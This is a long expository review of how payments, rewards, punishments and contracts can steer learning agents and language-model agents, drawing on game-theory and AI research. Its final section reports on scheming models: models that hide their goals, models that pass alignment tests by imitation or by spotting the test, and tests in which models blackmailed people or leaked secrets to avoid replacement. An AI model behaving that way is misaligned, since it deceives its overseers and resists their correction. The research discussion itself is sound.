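The theory predicts that people will pay as soon as they know enforcement is certain, but people in Lima took time to respond, which tied up the city's enforcement capacity while it waited. Threatening a small group made each threat stronger but left fewer people with a reason to pay that week, so Kapon and colleagues conclude that the city may do best to threaten somewhat more people than it could pursue. Being near the back of the line made people slightly less likely to pay.

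### When a shared fund should reward and when it should punish

In a large population, agents may copy others that are doing better. Cooperation then spreads if cooperators earn more than defectors, and an outside payer can affect their earnings by rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors. In models of this process, punishing a defector costs the payer money, as an investigation would, and nobody receives what the defector loses.

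Suppose the payer has a fund of 100 per round for 100 agents, and each unit it spends changes one agent's payoff by one unit. If there are 10 cooperators, it can give each of them 10 but take only about 1.1 from each of the 90 defectors. If there are 90 cooperators, it can give each of them only about 1.1 but take 10 from each of the 10 defectors. The payer has the most influence if it rewards cooperators while they are the minority and punishes defectors once defectors are the minority.

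More generally, suppose each unit spent on rewards adds r to a cooperator's payoff, and each unit spent on punishment takes p from a defector's. With a fund of B and m cooperators among N agents, a reward is worth rB/m and a punishment pB/(N − m). Rewarding is better as long as

m/N < r/(r + p)

If r and p are equal, the payer should switch at 50%. If punishment is 1.5 times as effective, it should switch at 40%.

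The switch matters because each method fails at a different point. Say defectors earn 1.5 more than cooperators before any incentives:

| Policy | Starting with 10 cooperators | Starting with 90 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Only reward | Rises to 67 | Falls to 67 |
| Only punish | Falls to 0 | Rises to 100 |
| Reward below 50, then punish | Rises to 100 | Rises to 100 |

Rewards stop working at 67 cooperators, because the fund then gives each of them only 1.5. Punishment works only when there are fewer than 67 defectors. If the fund switches between the two, it always changes the difference in payoffs by at least 2, so it can overcome any advantage from defecting that is smaller than 2. Either method alone can overcome the advantage from every starting point only if the advantage is below 1.

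Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) prove in *First carrot, then stick* that the best policy in a public goods game, where agents in small groups decide whether to pay into a common pool, is to switch abruptly from rewards to punishments. Dividing the fund between the two is never better, because the effect is linear in the share that goes to each. If rewards and punishments are equally effective, the payer should switch when 50% of agents contribute, whatever the size of the fund or the benefit from the pool.

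In their main example, contributions in each group of five are doubled and split equally among the members. A contribution of 1 returns 0.4 to the contributor, so an agent gains 0.6 by not contributing. Their equations imply that rewards alone or punishments alone need a fund of 0.60 per agent to reach full cooperation from any mixed starting point, while switching between the two needs about 0.31.

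Rewards also cost more than punishment once everyone cooperates, because the payer must keep rewarding every agent in every round, while a payer that punishes spends nothing until an agent defects. When Chen, Sasaki and colleagues introduced a single defector into a cooperating population, restoring full cooperation cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with punishment. A payer that punishes still needs to keep the fund in reserve to make the threat believable.

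They then placed 10,000 agents on a grid where each interacted with its four neighbours. With 0.22 per agent, rewards alone left scattered groups of cooperators among the defectors. The same amount produced full cooperation when the payer decided separately for each neighbourhood whether to reward or punish. Basing decisions on information about each neighbourhood worked better than using the average for the whole population, and the main results held despite errors by both the agents and the payer.

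People given both tools tend to do the opposite, rewarding first and switching to punishment when cooperation declines, which is when punishment has the least effect in this model.

Some projects need only a certain number of contributors. Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* (2026) describes a model by Alina Glaubitz and Feng Fu in which a group benefits only if contributions reach a threshold. Rewarding cooperators consistently split the population into steady volunteers and free-riders, which punishment never did. In the fund example, rewards similarly hold cooperation at 67, while punishment pushes it to 0 or 100. If 60 contributors are enough, rewards alone are sufficient, although the payer must keep spending the full 100 per round.

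### The cheapest incentive and the best one

A payer may prefer to choose the size of the incentive and then spend as little as possible. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes such a payer. The payer knows how many agents cooperate and either rewards all the cooperators or punishes all the defectors, whichever costs less. It switches between the two at the same point as before.

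They also give a formula for the smallest incentive θ that makes the long-run frequency of cooperation at least ω:

θ = D + ln[ω/(1 − ω)] / [(N − 1)β]

D is the advantage of defecting, and β measures how strongly agents respond to differences in payoffs when they decide whom to copy. Suppose 100 agents can each pay 1 to give another agent 2. Then D is 1.02, and with β = 1 the incentive must be 1.04 for 90% cooperation and 1.07 for 99%. Most of the incentive offsets the advantage of defecting, and raising the target from 90% to 99% adds little. With β = 0.1, the required incentives rise to 1.24 and 1.48.

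The formula assumes that any two agents are equally likely to meet. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2018 simulations by Han and colleagues in which agents interact only with their neighbours. In those simulations, a payer that looked at each neighbourhood could spend significantly less than one that looked only at the whole population.

The cheapest incentive isn't always the best for welfare. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measure welfare as the agents' total payoffs minus the payer's spending. A reward that reaches its recipient in full is only a transfer, but punishment lowers welfare twice, because the payer spends money and the defector loses payoff. With 100 agents and equally effective rewards and punishments, their formula favours rewards as long as each unit spent adds at least 0.09 to the recipient's payoff.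 The best amount of punishment was often zero, and to find an exception, they used a game in which cooperation produces 25 times what it costs.

However, their calculation counts only the periods when cooperators and defectors are both present. It leaves out the time after everyone has started to cooperate, when punishment costs nothing but rewards cost money in every round. This omission matters more for a payer with a limited budget than for welfare, since most of the reward money still reaches the agents.

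Some agents may already reward or punish each other at their own expense. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) find that outside rewards for these agents substantially improve both cooperation and welfare, while subsidies for agents that simply cooperate do little. Among outside penalties, only those on defectors work consistently. Penalising agents that punish others, which an institution might do if it regarded them as vigilantes, reduces cooperation and welfare in the model.

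## Trials with AI agents

In theory, a payment is a number added to an agent's payoff, but with AI agents it isn't obvious what to pay in practice, or whom. Researchers have tested payments on agents that learn in simulated games and on language models told to collect points. The trials differ in who pays, what the payer sees and whether anything limits the spending.

### What counts as a payment

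In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. A payment during training is an amount that the experimenter adds to this reward, so the algorithm also adjusts the agent to earn payments. The experimenter can add payments without subtracting them from anyone else's score, so any budget in such a trial is artificial.

Payments to a deployed language model usually do not change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An outsider can promise the model points in its prompt, but this may have no effect. The outsider can also pay the model's owner, who can change the model.

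Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest compute credits, discounts and priority access as payments. These may be cheap for a platform with idle machines, because a credit can save an agent's owner more than it costs the platform. They are worth little to an owner who runs an open model on their own hardware.

Who receives the payments also affects how quickly they can work. An agent in training may play millions of rounds, while the firm that owns it may reconsider its choice of model only a few times a year. Guarantees that need a million rounds of learning are therefore of little use for steering owners, and the one-shot theory of promises seems to suit this case better.

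### Who can see and pay for what

The parties that might want to steer AI agents are in very different positions. This is roughly what each can do without special legal powers or agreements:

| Payer | What it can observe | What it can pay or charge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own agents | Prompts, tool calls, outputs and weights | Reward during training |
| Platform | Messages and transactions on its servers, and the choice of model if it hosts the models | Credits, discounts, fees, priority access |
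| Regulator | Published results, complaints, incident reports and occasional audits | Subsidies and fines for owners |

The developer sees the most of what agents do, and it has the least need for payments because it can retrain or replace an agent. A regulator can offer money and impose fines, but it often sees only outcomes. A platform is between the two, and most of the theory on observed actions fits platforms best.

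Even a developer has incomplete information about its agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervisor that delegates parts of a task to several agents. Each agent works from its own context (the text it has been given or has found), which the supervisor does not automatically receive. The supervisor may be able to read an agent's weights, but nobody can reliably predict the agent's actions from them. The agent's written reasoning may be missing or may not reflect how it reached its decision.

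Rauba and colleagues add that complete monitoring would often defeat the purpose of delegating. A person might need longer to check every step than to do the task. A supervising model can work for longer, but the records of all the agents may not fit in its context.

Unlike an ordinary employer, a developer can run copies of an agent in situations that never arose and see how they respond. This lets the developer estimate parts of the agent's strategy that don't show up in actual play. The estimate will be wrong if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently, a possibility that Rauba and colleagues take seriously.

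### Agents that learn to pay each other

Some of the earlier trials had no outside payer. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent used a second neural network to decide how much to reward the others after seeing their actions. Training penalized this network for the rewards it gave, which discouraged waste. Each reward was capped at 2 or 3, depending on the game, with no limit on the total.

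A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many games later, so an ordinary learning agent that can give rewards gets no prompt sign that they worked. Yang and colleagues' agents instead calculate how a slightly different reward would have changed the recipient's next learning step, and how that change would have affected their own earnings, then adjust their rewards accordingly.

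In the game Escape Room, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. The best total for two agents is therefore 9. With three agents, two have to pull the lever, so the best total is 8. Yang and colleagues' agents came close to both totals in 20 runs, while ordinary learners ended up with negative totals. The result fits the price formula, since a reward just above 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile and rewards were capped at 2.

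Their version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how a player can misuse such rewards. When both agents could pay, they both cooperated, and their combined payoff was about −2. When only one could pay, it rewarded the other for cooperating but defected itself, and the combined payoff fell to about −3.

In another game, Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. One agent learned to clean, and the other learned to collect the apples and pay the cleaner. To see what the payer was rewarding, Yang and colleagues periodically paired it with simple scripted agents. For much of the training, it paid them significantly more for removing waste than for aiming at waste and missing. After 40,000 games it also paid for misses, probably because the cleaner no longer missed and the payer had stopped learning to tell hits from misses.

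A mediator that learns its promises from experience may forget the ones that make steering cheap, which could be a serious problem. These promises concern events that rarely or never happen once the agents comply, so the mediator gets little feedback on them.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what happens, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts. The transfers always add up to zero, like the fines of Polevoy and Dziubiński. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a defector pays the other player 1.5:

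| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Player 1 defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. The contract makes cooperating the dominant strategy. Both players prefer to sign, because otherwise they would both defect and get −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible has the highest possible welfare. However, the agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain, so the others are no better off than without one. The result fails if two or more agents can propose contracts. The contract has to identify who deviated, so it must depend on every agent's actions unless the next state of the game shows who it was.

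In the experiments, each contract had one adjustable number with a cap, such as up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed in Cleanup. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents all reached the best outcome. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, standard training did less well because the agents settled on contracts before they had learned to act under them.

Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents on randomly chosen contracts for the first nine tenths of training, before letting them learn which contracts to propose and accept. Welfare in Cleanup was then at least as high as when a central program controlled all the agents. Contracts also raised welfare substantially in another game, where a small payment is enough to improve the outcome because an ambulance that loses 100 for every step of delay can pay cars that lose only 1 to wait.

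### An outside payer for learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts need an enforcer but no outside funding. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) added an outside principal that pays the agents, and they describe the result as a way to learn k-implementation.

The main trial used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid of 49 squares for 50 steps. An agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Welfare is highest if each agent leaves the other's coins alone, but a selfish agent takes both kinds.

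The principal sees all actions and recommends a move to each agent at every step. It looks for the smallest payments that make following the recommendation each agent's best choice, whatever the other agent does. Total payments have no cap, but the principal's objective penalizes spending. A unit of welfare counts ten times as much as a unit of payment, so the principal will not give up much welfare to save money.

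During training, welfare matched that of fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just over 30% of that welfare. The principal then faced new agents that had to learn the game from scratch. Welfare and payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the agents followed the recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states. On average, neither agent would have gained much by always following the recommendations, so most of the disobedience was probably harmless.

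The payoffs help explain the size of the total payment. An agent that leaves a coin for the other agent gives up 0.2 so that the other can earn 1. The principal has to repay only the 0.2, but it has to do so each time an agent leaves a coin.

Ivanov and colleagues also distributed the same amount of money as a constant proportion of welfare. This raised welfare much less, because it overpaid agents in some situations and left them with a reason to deviate in others. A mediator with limited funds therefore gains a lot from knowing when an agent is tempted to deviate. On a smaller grid, the principal had to add small payments to keep the agents from deviating.

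In a separate test with only one agent, the principal could not see actions and had to pay for outcomes. In randomly generated games with several steps, it came within 1% to 2% of the best possible result, even though it recommended the best action in only about 90% of states. Its errors were probably in states that seldom arose or mattered little.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a mediator that makes decisions for agents instead of paying them. At regular intervals, each agent chooses whether to commit to the mediator for a fixed number of steps or to play independently. The mediator acts for the agents that commit and learns to maximise their combined reward. This is useful where agents are more willing to give up control than anyone is to fund payments.

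### Learning through an equilibrium

In Ivanov and colleagues' work, the principal learns payments for one game at a time. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) describes a single neural network trained to design payments for a whole class of games.

Changing a payment affects both how much the principal keeps on success and how likely success is. Suppose success is worth 1 to a principal that promises its agents a total of 0.20 on success, and in the resulting equilibrium the project succeeds half the time. Profit is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If the principal promises 0.21 and nothing else changes, profit falls to 0.395. But if the higher payment moves the agents to an equilibrium with a 52% chance of success, profit rises to 0.52 × 0.79 = 0.411. The network can learn that the increase is worthwhile only if its training accounts for how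 the equilibrium responds.

Equilibria make this hard to calculate. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and a tiny change in payments can make one disappear, so the predicted behaviour jumps. Thoma and colleagues use correlated equilibria instead, in which agents may receive recommendations. The average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the set has no gaps. From this set they select the equilibrium with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the agents' incentives allow. There is exactly one, and it moves gradually as the payments change. (They also let agents tolerate a missed gain of 0.01, because otherwise the set can shrink to a single point and the calculation breaks down.)

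Each training step then works as follows:

1. The design network receives a description of a game and proposes payments.
2. Adding the payments to the agents' original payoffs gives a new game.
3. A second network, already trained to predict equilibria, estimates the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the new game.
4. The program calculates the designer's loss at that equilibrium, such as negative profit.
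5. It works backwards through the second network to find how each payment affected the loss, and adjusts the design network to reduce it.

In symbols, let θ be the weights of the design network, G the game with payments, σ the equilibrium and L the loss. The adjustment follows

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂σ) × (dσ/dG) × (dG/dθ)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the payments, and the product is the effect of the agents' response. The second network supplies dσ/dG, and its weights stay fixed during this training.

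One test problem was a contract task with hidden actions. Two agents each had between 2 and 16 actions, and their choices affected the probabilities of 2 to 10 possible outcomes. The principal saw only the outcome and could promise each agent a non-negative payment that depended on it. Total payments had no budget limit, but they reduced the principal's profit.

The table gives the average change in profit compared with offering no contract, and the share of games in which the contracts did not harm the principal. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent must decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it, so fewer deviations are possible.

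| Equilibrium | As predicted by the second network | Calculated exactly | Calculated exactly, after a local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25, 79% | 0.05, 52% | 0.29, 93% |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33, 83% | 0.20, 75% | 0.52, 97% |

The contracts scored well under the network that predicted equilibria but much worse under exact calculation. With correlated equilibria, they lowered the principal's profit in nearly half the games. The design network had apparently learned to exploit the prediction network's errors. Thoma and colleagues suggest continuing to train the prediction network on the games that the design network generates.

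A short search for better payments in each game removed most of the harm. A mediator could therefore use the network to propose payments quickly and then improve them with exact calculations. Which equilibrium the agents will play remains a concern. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is neither the best nor the worst for the principal, so a good result there does not rule out a bad one in another equilibrium.

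The same method worked better in one respect when the designer could see actions and charge taxes. In that task, the agents chose machines for their jobs, and the designer wanted the last machine to finish sooner. In exact calculations using coarse correlated equilibria, the taxes did no harm in 84% of games. Both tasks used tables listing every combination of actions, and these tables quickly become too large as the number of agents grows.

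### Vouchers for the owners of bargaining agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz studied payments using records from GLEE, a benchmark in which pairs of language models bargain under dozens of market conditions. In their game, two owners, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them. Each owner's payoff is the average that their side earned in the recorded negotiations between the two chosen models.

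Without a mediator, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice earns about 0.047 and Bob about 0.026, for a welfare of 0.073. Madmon and Tennenholtz compare this with two kinds of mediation:

| Mediation | Welfare before payments | Expected payments | Welfare minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Only certain Gemini models allowed | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |
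| Recommendations with vouchers | 0.095 | 0.007 | 0.088 |

Restricting the models raises welfare by about 11%, and recommendations with vouchers raise it by about 30%. If each unit of payment counts as a loss, the net gain with vouchers is still about 20%.

The restriction works only if the platform also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays available, there is a second equilibrium in which both owners choose it and welfare is lower than with no restriction. The platform would then have to rely on luck or use Monderer and Tennenholtz's free promises to select the better equilibrium.

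#### The linear program

To find the best vouchers, the mediator solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Let Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ be Alice's and Bob's payoffs when Alice uses model i and Bob uses model j. The mediator chooses three numbers for each pair:

- pᵢⱼ, the probability of recommending the pair;
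- rᵢⱼ, the expected payment to Alice for that pair;
- cᵢⱼ, the expected payment to Bob for that pair.

It maximises

the sum over all pairs of pᵢⱼ(Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ) − λ(rᵢⱼ + cᵢⱼ)

where λ is the weight on spending. Madmon and Tennenholtz set it to 1. The probabilities must add up to 1, and no payment can be negative. In addition, each owner must do best by following its recommendation if the other does. For Alice, this means that for every recommended model i and every alternative i′,

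the sum over j of pᵢⱼ(Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢ′ⱼ) + rᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The first part is what Alice gains or loses by following instead of switching, averaged over the models that Bob might be using. If she loses, the payments have to cover the loss. The same condition applies to Bob. With 13 models each, there are 507 unknowns and 312 of these conditions, which a computer can handle easily.

The program stays linear because rᵢⱼ is an expected payment, the voucher multiplied by the probability pᵢⱼ of recommending the pair. The voucher is therefore rᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ. In the solution, the mediator recommends one pair 65% of the time, with an expected payment to Alice of 0.0068. Each time it recommends that pair, she receives a voucher of about 0.0104, or 22% of what she earns without a mediator.

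In the published solution, two tiny payments to Bob are for pairs that the mediator never recommends, so he could never collect them. The mediator can move these payments to pairs it does recommend without changing the cost, because the condition for Bob depends only on his total expected payment for each model. The most the mediator then owes at once is about 0.0104, roughly 40% more than the average of 0.0073.

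The program discourages spending but does not cap it. To limit average spending to K, the mediator can require the sum of rᵢⱼ + cᵢⱼ over all pairs to be at most K. If K is instead the reserve, the mediator can require rᵢⱼ + cᵢⱼ ≤ K × pᵢⱼ for every pair. The program remains linear with either constraint, and the second also rules out payments for pairs that the mediator never recommends.

Following the recommendations is an equilibrium of this scheme, but not necessarily the only one. Extra promises like those in Monderer and Tennenholtz's implementation device would make following them a dominant strategy, but would require a larger reserve.

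#### What the numbers mean

Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated what rational owners would do, using payoffs that older models had earned in past negotiations, but did not try to steer any actual owners. Newer models would change the payoffs and probably the best recommendations. The vouchers are just large enough to make owners indifferent, so a small error in the recorded averages could leave some vouchers too small. A real platform would have to offer larger vouchers to be safe and check whether owners value credits as much as the cash they replace.

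Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objections that markets for AI agents may correct themselves, and that intervention could stifle innovation or make all agents alike. They reply that not every interaction needs a mediator, and that researchers should find ways to tell when one is necessary. This is reasonable, but finding those ways is the hard part, and they leave it open. Before a platform could justify the cost of moving owners away from an equilibrium, it would need to know that the equilibrium is bad and likely to last.

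They also consider fairness. Mediation can make one owner worse off while raising the total, and it can hurt outsiders, such as the makers of a tool that the mediator discourages. They propose building these concerns into the model, for example by requiring that nobody loses or by treating the tool makers as players. This is easy for the two owners because the program can require each one's expected payoff, including vouchers, to be at least what it was without mediation. Outsiders are harder to protect because the mediator first has to notice that they are affected.

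### How language models respond to payments

The study of bargaining agents assumes that owners respond rationally. Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models themselves respond, using four games in which selfish play leads to bad results. They told six models to maximise their own points. The newest were from late 2025 and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash.

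In one set of trials, Tewolde and colleagues let models sign contracts. Each model proposed a schedule of payments between the players, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if every player accepted it. The payments added up to zero, so there was no outside payer and no budget. The trials also tested repeated play, reputation and a third party to which models could delegate their decisions, and compared these with contracts.

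The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
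| Handing over decisions | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts were the most effective arrangement in the mixed population. Models usually explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and the likely equilibrium, the kind of reasoning the theory assumes. The users' switch helped because models that handled the contracts badly earned less and became rare.

The models were also fairly good at designing payments. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. They did worse in a game where one player must trust another to share a return. For most models, between 50% and 67% of proposals succeeded in that game.

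Some models did not respond as the theory assumes. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, sometimes recognised that an action was dominant but still randomised to stay unpredictable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts and earned only 0.56 on average. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

More surprisingly, contracts were the only arrangement that did not solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B. In theory the stag hunt is the easiest case, since suitable promises select the good equilibrium for free. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. A mediator dealing with such models may do better with a simple promise than with the promise that needs the smallest reserve.

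These results support the theory for capable models instructed to maximise points. They don't show that a model will respond to a payment when its instructions don't mention it, or when the payment conflicts with something else the model has learned to value. One reason for caution is that the models in GT-HarmBench cooperated at very different rates in the same prisoner's dilemmas.

### Employees with hidden goals

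Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat groups of AI agents as principal-agent problems whenever the agents have private information and goals that conflict with the principal's. Their main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They map scheming onto two problems that economists already study. One is hidden action, as when a deployed model acts against its principal's wishes and conceals it. The other is hidden type, as when a model pretends to be aligned until people trust it, like a seller who conceals a car's defects.

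One reply to the objection that language models may not be rational is that developers train them to optimise an objective, which makes rational choice a natural way to describe them, perhaps more so than it is for people. However, the training objective need not match the payoffs of the game a model later plays.

Hidden types, such as whether a model is aligned, are a particular problem for rewards. If a misaligned model can imitate an aligned one during testing, a reward of any size for passing the test goes to both.

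Penalties could also backfire. Rauba and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Threatening to replace a model that breaks a rule may give it a reason to do something worse.

They recommend combining incentives with audits, reputation systems and tests that reveal an agent's type. They admit that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and suggest treating the decision to deploy the model as the start of the contract.

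*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that training a model on human ratings may not be enough to control what it does as an agent. It proposes extending alignment research from single models to the rules for groups of them, and designing the roles, incentives, monitoring and accountability of the whole system.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Huang, Truong and colleagues, argues that good individual models may not be enough, because agents share limited resources such as computing power, databases and open-source code. Together they can exhaust or damage these resources even if each agent is aligned. An incentive scheme for such a group has to account for the total use of the resource, which cannot be determined from any single agent's behaviour.

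*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out seven design principles and calls for experiments that compare institutions systematically. It also says that people must keep legitimate authority over a group's objectives and over which risks are acceptable.
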